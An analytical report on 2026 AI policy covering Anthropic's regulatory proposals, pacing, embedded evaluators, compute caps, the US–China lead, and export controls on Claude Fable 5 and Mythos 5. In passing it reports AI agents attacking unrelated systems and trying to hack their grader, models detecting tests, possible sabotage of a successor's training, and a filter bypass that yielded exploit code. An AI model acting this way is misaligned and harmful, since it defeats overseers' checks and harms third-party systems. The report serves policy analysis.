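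Anthropic describes several ways to give an agency the power to stop a model. The agency could act if a company had not published a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could fine the company, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model that people were already using.

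The June proposal is a big change from Anthropic's position in 2024, when it didn't want California to act before any harm had occurred merely because a safety plan was inadequate. Under the proposal, an evaluator's finding of serious risk would be enough to allow action before any harm.

A government could abuse such a power to punish a company it dislikes, so Anthropic lists some protections. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every remedy, except that in an emergency it could issue a temporary order, which would lapse if a judge didn't uphold it. They could require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and give companies a fast appeal. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, but then it couldn't act on a danger it had spotted if the company and its evaluator had both missed it.

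The framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but Anthropic's framework does not require anyone's approval before a release. The evaluator reviews the company's latest six-monthly report, so a new model might be on sale for months before an outsider assesses it. Anthropic firmly recommends only the tests, disclosures and penalties. It offers the blocking powers as options and says lawmakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model".

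OpenAI's rival plan has the opposite weakness. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would require a government test before release, but the testers could not block the model, and the company could release it if the testers missed a deadline. A law that combined OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's blocking power would be much closer to what the FAA does.

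### Why Amodei decided that AI should slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that testing would not be enough unless companies also improved their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

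His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't explain how he reached that forecast. He admitted there had been similar but milder incidents at Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss this one as a rival's mistake.

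Amodei still thinks the pause many people called for in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying those models to solve such problems, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show the problems clearly, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

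This is convincing about laboratory research but less so about institutions. Governments could have used the time since 2023 to train evaluators and agree on standards for them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Governments could have started that work without a pause, but they needed a law requiring the tests, as Amodei had proposed in 2023.

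The September essay has three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that the proposed deal with China also includes a speed limit. Amodei wrote that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

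The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was more suspicious and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection applies to a private agreement among the leading companies, which could also keep newcomers out. It is weaker against the law Amodei proposed in November, which would let officials overrule those companies.

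### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights a candid explanation from the essay: Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Apollo adds that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from the idea because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about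 timing is sound.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the testing organisation METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company computers and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its conclusions, though Anthropic can make it remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

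Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

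He is right about authority, since a bank can't make its supervisors leave. A law guaranteeing access would fix that, but it would not by itself solve the problem of close ties, which are hard to avoid when so few people understand frontier models. Accenture's staff are less likely to share METR's social circle, but the company has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation.

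### The five principles and the waiting period

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law based on five principles. Anthropic had already taken a voluntary step towards most of them:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Publishes risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed |
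| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders; power to block releases, training and internal use | Has paused general releases of new frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's at every frontier company | Has given this access to a METR team |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first before a much more capable model may help improve future ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
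| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks |

The biggest advance on the June framework is the power to stop training and internal use. In June, Anthropic focused on the models a company deploys, but a model that its developer never releases can still escape, attack other systems or help build a more dangerous successor.

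Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wanted the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. In June, Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state laws on catastrophic risk if the federal rules were at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the federal law should mainly be a minimum and that a company that obeys the law should remain liable if it carelessly causes harm.

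The speed limit is the newest of the five. Amodei doesn't object to companies using AI to write code and filter training data, as they have long done. He intends the waiting period to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and the successor builds the next, without human intervention or understanding.

Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March. Under a 60-day wait, it could sell the model immediately if the model had passed its tests, but could not use it to improve future frontier models until 30 April. Its researchers would keep using older models until then. The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar rule with a nine-month wait. Amodei's wait is between a fifth and a third as long, although the responsible agency could extend it substantially.

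The effect of the wait would depend on how the law defines its terms. It would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Long training runs also produce usable intermediate versions, and lawmakers would have to decide whether those count. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety and security research (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). If the law did the same, officials would have to tell safety research from capability research, which is also the hardest part of enforcing a cap on research compute.

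Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. He used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay from each measure, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
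| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The legally required wait delays the first milestone by less than the length of the wait, because older models and human researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. His colleagues Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap on research compute from the same date would delay very rapid progress by about a year. Their milestone was slightly different, but the gap between the estimates is large enough to suggest that the cap would slow AI down far more than the wait would.

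### What a cap would stop and tests would not

None of the five principles limits how much compute a company may use. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what models can do, while Lifland thinks that a cap on research compute is more promising. The examples below compare the June and November proposals with a ceiling on single training runs, such as Aguirre's, and a cap of 20% on the share of compute used for capability research, such as Dean and Larsen's:

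| Case | Anthropic's proposals | Ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per run | 20% research cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP whose model passes every test | Allowed | Banned | Allowed if it fits in the 20% |
| A large company's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model that helps people make biological weapons | The agency could block it | Allowed | Allowed |
| A much stronger model that starts improving its successor the day after training | Banned for 60 to 90 days | Allowed | Allowed within the 20% |
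| Two thirds of a company's compute on capability research, using older models | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A small company's 5 × 10^24 FLOP model that is good at hacking | Not covered by the June rules | Allowed | Allowed |

The caps in this table are simpler than their supporters' plans. Aguirre, for instance, would add licences and strict liability, which would deal with the biological weapons.

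A blocking power is useful only if somebody recognises the danger and can defend that judgement in court. Lifland supports the power but expects decisions to be disputed, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. Models that can detect testing make assessment harder. A cap works even when nobody has noticed a danger, but it also stops harmless models and lets small dangerous ones through.

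Tests are a better answer to misuse, because evaluators know roughly what to look for. They can ask a model for help with a virus and have experts judge the answers. A cap is a better answer to fast progress, because nobody can yet test for the dangers it brings. In September, Amodei gave fast progress as his first reason for slowing down. The waiting period also addresses it, but only modestly by Lifland's estimates. Amodei's fifth principle could slow AI much more if an agency set strict thresholds, but he hasn't given numbers for them.

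### Whether Anthropic's own steps are enough

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He would extend it if progress by January was not good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

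The pause in general releases, which Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, is a separate measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the pause has already delayed some launches and will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse a model. The pause protects the public from misuse but does little about recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model in its own research once the 14 days are over.

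Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, are following. This may matter more than the six-week delay, since it takes skilled people away from capability research for longer.

In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, including reinforcement learning on existing models. The estimate covers only lost time, so it doesn't measure whether the delay makes the next model safer and harder to steal, which was Amodei's stated aim.

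Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence that delaying the model will cost the company little, since the price had fallen the week before and may have risen for other reasons. Nolan also describes Anthropic's rift with parts of the AI safety community. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

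Some critics want much more than longer delays. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it.

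These voluntary steps bind only Anthropic, so its competitors can keep going. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a race to the top. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

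RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argues that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with a less careful company in the lead, Anthropic would make things worse by dropping out, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but they are only his illustration. If Anthropic's presence makes every company move faster, staying in the race could lower both figures.

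Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on reinforcement learning anyway. A reply suggests that an employee would expose such a trick. METR's team might also be able to check, if it can see records of what Anthropic's chips were doing in November and December.

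## Whether a lead over China makes room to slow down at home

Anthropic's support for chip controls and its newer support for limits at home both rest on the idea that a country well ahead can take its time. If chip controls lengthen the American lead, American companies can use part of it to make their models safer and still finish first. The controls would then make strict domestic rules possible.

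Amodei had made this argument to the Senate in 2023. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its own systems were safe. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Opponents of American AI laws were warning that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct" and offered export controls as the way to slow down without being overtaken, though he admitted they might prove futile.

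In January 2026, in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped. He thought a modest slowdown was possible if the democracies first denied those countries chips. Anthropic's 2028 paper, published in May 2026, said that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind.

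By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He also predicted that his proposed measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

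### What a slowdown costs

Suppose that both countries normally improve their models at the same speed, and count the lead in months of progress at that speed. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, then:

months of lead lost = months of slowdown × (1 − US speed ÷ Chinese speed)

A year at half speed costs six months.

| Lead at the start | Lead after 12 months at half speed | Time at half speed until China draws level |
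|---|---|---|
| 4 months (estimates for 2026) | None; China is 2 months ahead | 8 months |
| 7 months (average for 2023 to 2025) | 1 month | 14 months |
| 12 months (low end of Anthropic's hopes for 2028) | 6 months | 2 years |
| 24 months (high end) | 18 months | 4 years |

Anthropic estimated in May that American models were "at least several months" ahead, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* uses almost the same words. Today's lead could therefore let American developers work at half speed for about a year, and possibly much less, before China caught up. In the 2025 interview, Amodei imagined giving up a quarter of the lead, which would now be four to eight weeks.

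The waiting period he proposed in November would take two to five months by Lifland's estimates, which is longer but still roughly within the US lead. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September is too long. Each month of delay shortens the lead by a month if China keeps going, so this would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. With today's lead, China would end up five to 20 months ahead.

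Amodei nevertheless wrote that coordinated pacing does not have to mean giving up the American lead. That can be true only if China also slows down or the United States is moving faster than it must to stay ahead.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, without meaning to, because they would have less to copy. If half of China's progress comes from copying, halving the American speed would reduce China's to three quarters of what it was. A year at half speed would then shrink the American lead by three months, instead of the six months if China kept its full speed.

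But a developer seven months behind still has seven months of American work to learn from, so it could keep up its speed for a while after American companies slowed down. Dependence on copying would do more to stop China from overtaking the United States than from catching up. Anthropic also wants to end distillation. If it succeeds, Chinese developers will progress more slowly, but their progress will depend less on how fast American companies go.

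The forecast of a wider lead is harder to combine with a slowdown. For the lead to grow from six months to 24 within three years, China would have to progress at half the American speed. If American companies were themselves going at half speed, China would have to stand still. The chip controls have had nothing close to that effect so far, since the measured gap has narrowed in 2026. By the rough formula used earlier for China's lag, tighter controls would add only two to four months to the lead, enough to offset four to eight months at half speed.

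### Speed to spare

Parrack thinks America's real advantage is computing power, and that counting the lead in months misses this. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, but he thinks the American company could still do research about 1.9 times as fast.

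Those two numbers imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power. If so, the American company could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own research compute. Under Dean and Larsen's 20% cap on capability research, it would move about as fast as an uncapped Chinese company that devoted two thirds of its compute to such research. On these figures, even a fairly strict American limit would barely shrink the lead.

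But if American companies were really doing research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown by nearly half a month every month, and it hasn't. Chinese developers most likely make up the difference by copying. American companies can therefore slow down without losing their lead only if they can keep their methods and models from being copied. Parrack largely accepts this. He calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or distil American models, and argues that going slower would give companies time to improve their security.

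He also doubts that rushing saves as much time as it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. Working at a steadier pace might add very little time if it avoided such problems.

A country that falls back to parity in research could still run far more AI than its rival. Parrack puts the overall American advantage in computing power at nine to one. If China spent half of its computing power on research and the United States spent the same absolute amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. This surplus matters a lot if national power depends on how many AI workers a country can run, and less if one much better model can defeat many weaker ones.

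### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A lead over China allows AI companies to be careful but doesn't give them a reason to be. American models were on average seven months ahead of Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, and American companies used that time to keep building. Anthropic, for example, asked the government for 50 gigawatts of power.

Anthropic's description of success in the 2028 paper has the same problem. In its good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If the country were slowing down for safety, its lead would shrink. The scenario does give democracies time to set rules for AI, but it also has American companies releasing models with large jumps in ability. In his December 2025 testimony, Chhabra (2025) wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and a government with that aim would never decide that its lead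 was large enough to slow down.

Even a government willing to slow down would have trouble knowing how many months it had. Some colleagues of the China analyst Huey Meei Chang argued that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down temporarily. Chang called this reasonable, but she warned in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that nobody had the means to know how long the lead would last. Estimates of the lead have improved since then, but they still leave out unreleased models.

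A company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, which are usually closer behind it than China is. Amodei's answer is a law, because, as he told ChinaTalk, a single law can bind all the American companies at once, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. This is a good answer, but it means that chip controls alone give companies time to slow down without obliging any of them to use it. Until November 2026, Anthropic asked for chip controls without a domestic limit on the pace of AI development.

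In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding questions whether a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, when teams keep their capabilities private, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low capability but less dangerous at high capability. The result he quotes suggests that competition isn't always harmful, but it concerns the number of competitors rather than the gap between them, so it doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that a bigger lead leaves more time for tests.

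Anthropic has some evidence that it matters which country leads. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by last year, according to the 2028 paper. When US government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse. Amodei cites the attack on Hugging Face as his main warning about loss of control, and that attack involved agents from an American company.

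### The security dilemma

A government that protects itself can frighten its rival into responding, and both may end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Chip controls may well fit this pattern, because Washington presents them as defensive, while Beijing sees a rival trying to hold back its economy and army.

In June, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An attack on Taiwan would also threaten the factories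 that make nearly all of America's AI chips.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise warns that the American approach could lead to conflict and undo progress towards a global safety framework. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that winning the race would bring a lasting advantage, pointing out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

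One reply is that China was already racing. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the United States restricted AI chips, so lifting the controls wouldn't end the competition. Parity is dangerous too, because each country would fear that the other would pull ahead with its next model, and neither could risk waiting.

How much a lead provokes China depends on how decisive AI turns out to be. If Ding is right that armies take decades to absorb a new technology, a one-year lead threatens China very little, but it is also worth little to the United States. If Amodei is right, the lead is extremely valuable and Beijing has strong reasons to prevent it. The chip controls are therefore most dangerous if the belief that best justifies them is true. Anthropic doesn't address this danger in the 2028 paper, where it calls an overwhelming American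 advantage a powerful deterrent.

Slowing down at home could reduce the danger, because China has less to fear from a rival that uses its lead for safety tests than from one that uses it to pull further ahead. This depends on Chinese officials being able to tell the difference. Embedded evaluators and published figures on research compute would give them some evidence.

### Asking for help from a country under restrictions

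The third step of Amodei's September plan is an agreement with China. Chinese commentators replied that he was contradicting himself. In the Global Times article that People's Daily carried, technology analyst Xiang Ligang said that Amodei admits the world needs China's cooperation to slow AI down, yet calls for restrictions on its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from Chinese open models. The Global Times is a state newspaper and chose its experts accordingly, but that doesn't make Xiang's point wrong.

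Rivals can restrict each other's access to technology and still make deals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their nuclear missiles, while Western export controls kept advanced computers out of the Soviet bloc. Anthropic goes further and argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead.

A lead gives Washington something to bargain with, since it could offer to slow down or to sell chips. But in November Amodei proposed seeking coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", which rules out offering chips. China would then have to accept a deal in which both countries slow down and the United States stays ahead. It might still agree if it feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, but it has little reason to if it mainly fears the United States.

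Ding notes that, in practice, tighter chip controls will also undermine cooperation with China, particularly if features built into the chips become useful for verifying an agreement. Beijing is unlikely to trust American monitoring hardware while Washington is using chips against China, though Ding allows that the controls may still be worthwhile.

Amodei used to expect very little from diplomacy. In early 2025 he thought agreements with China might make things 10% safer, and that only compelling evidence of a threat to every country could achieve more. He told people who wanted a pause that they should first produce this evidence. The agent attacks of summer 2026 provide at least some of it.

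In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the premise that China would keep racing while America slowed down, calling it one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. If he is right, a slowdown would not shrink America's lead. No American government has tested this by slowing down first, and the consequences of being wrong could be serious.

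The two governments have taken a small first step toward cooperation. Anthropic published its 2028 paper on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China, as The Decoder noted. In September Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in return. According to Amodei, who welcomed the result, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help with the security dilemma. If American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers, as they have broken into others, Washington could explain this before Beijing took it for an attack. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country may train, so it doesn't reduce what the US would lose by slowing down.

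### A coalition or a treaty

For the longer term, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, approve each other's AI-designed drugs faster and defend one another with AI, including drones and cyberdefences. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

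This resembles the diffusion rule with a way to move up, which Anthropic had asked for in 2025. It would also make a slowdown easier to enforce, because a company could not escape American limits by moving to an allied country. Whether governments join would depend on how much they gain, and the middle-tier countries that resented the diffusion rule may not like a new American-led group much better.

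The coalition offers no quick route to an agreement with China, however. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to change how it governs to join. Until then, the coalition would mainly increase the pressure on China, and its mutual defence would add to the security dilemma.

Lifland proposes the reverse order. The United States would first pause American AI research to show Beijing that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. MIRI's draft treaty is a strict example of such a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Amodei wants to do now.

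Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. A lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough for Amodei's extra year or two, but Lifland expects the work to take many years, and no export control could produce a lead that long. If Lifland is right, the United States can't gain enough time by holding China back and needs an agreement with China, however unlikely one seems.

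If the United States paused completely under Lifland's plan and China carried on, the American lead would shrink by a month every month, so a lead of four to seven months would be gone within seven months. American and Soviet negotiators needed two and a half years to reach their 1972 agreement. Lifland's pause would probably have to end before a treaty was ready, unless China slowed down during the talks.

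## Export-control law used on Anthropic's own models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used the law behind its chip controls against Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying system. Fable 5 was on general sale and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

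### From Amazon's warning to the last letter

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House, according to a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Senior officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Amodei had several tense calls with them. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon.

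Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to the Reuters story by Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that weekend asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

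Anthropic made some concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also promised the government early access to its most capable future models and computing power for testing them. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, whose exact terms are secret.

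### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability and said its unwillingness to deal with the problem had destroyed trust. In July the State Department's Jacob Helberg said the aim had been to keep infrastructure safe, as Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead*.

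The fears about foreign spies and infrastructure are consistent with each other. But the complaint of recklessness is about Anthropic's conduct, while the rule Lutnick cited is about who might end up using an export and for what.

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the affair a misunderstanding and said officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, China's military could have got the same code from a Chinese model.

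Administration officials told FOX Business something more serious, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies that the technique did this. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing unit, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding weakens the government's case considerably, though officials had to decide within a day and could not be sure how far the bypass went.

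The two accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in the first call and asked only that Anthropic take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both accounts can be largely true if Anthropic offered to repair the model but would not withdraw it on so little evidence.

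Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, which made the order look like further punishment. But the administration was also pressuring OpenAI, which released its next models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Politics may have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic, but it was probably not their only motive.

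### How a law about exports stopped sales at home

The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

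For models, the order applied even inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore treated like a customer in Canada. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

Anthropic had no quick way to separate the two groups. It doesn't ask users their nationality when they register, and they can easily disguise their location, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. An American could also pass the model's answers on to a foreigner. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have checked identities as banks do, but the order applied immediately. American businesses had a similar problem with their foreign staff and with software that sent requests to Fable 5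 automatically, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

An export order like this one restricts a model's release much more than its development. The order didn't limit Anthropic's computing power or forbid it to train a successor, though it could have slowed research by keeping foreign staff away from the models, including people who might have been needed to repair the filters. A company that trained a dangerous model with American staff and kept it in-house would not be exporting anything, so export law is a poor substitute for a cap on research compute or for the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November.

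### Whether using a model is an export at all

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licences to keep goods from military intelligence services. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, the second power covers the services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and some embargoed countries. Lutnick applied it to everyone who was not American, so users outside those countries, such as a hospital in Norway, also lost access.

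Even for China, it isn't clear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But the order covered all use of the models, including requests for a recipe, so the government would have to show that the filters could not be trusted.
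- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted, and it is the hardest to call an export. BIS's old advice that renting computing power is not an export applied to software used over a network too.

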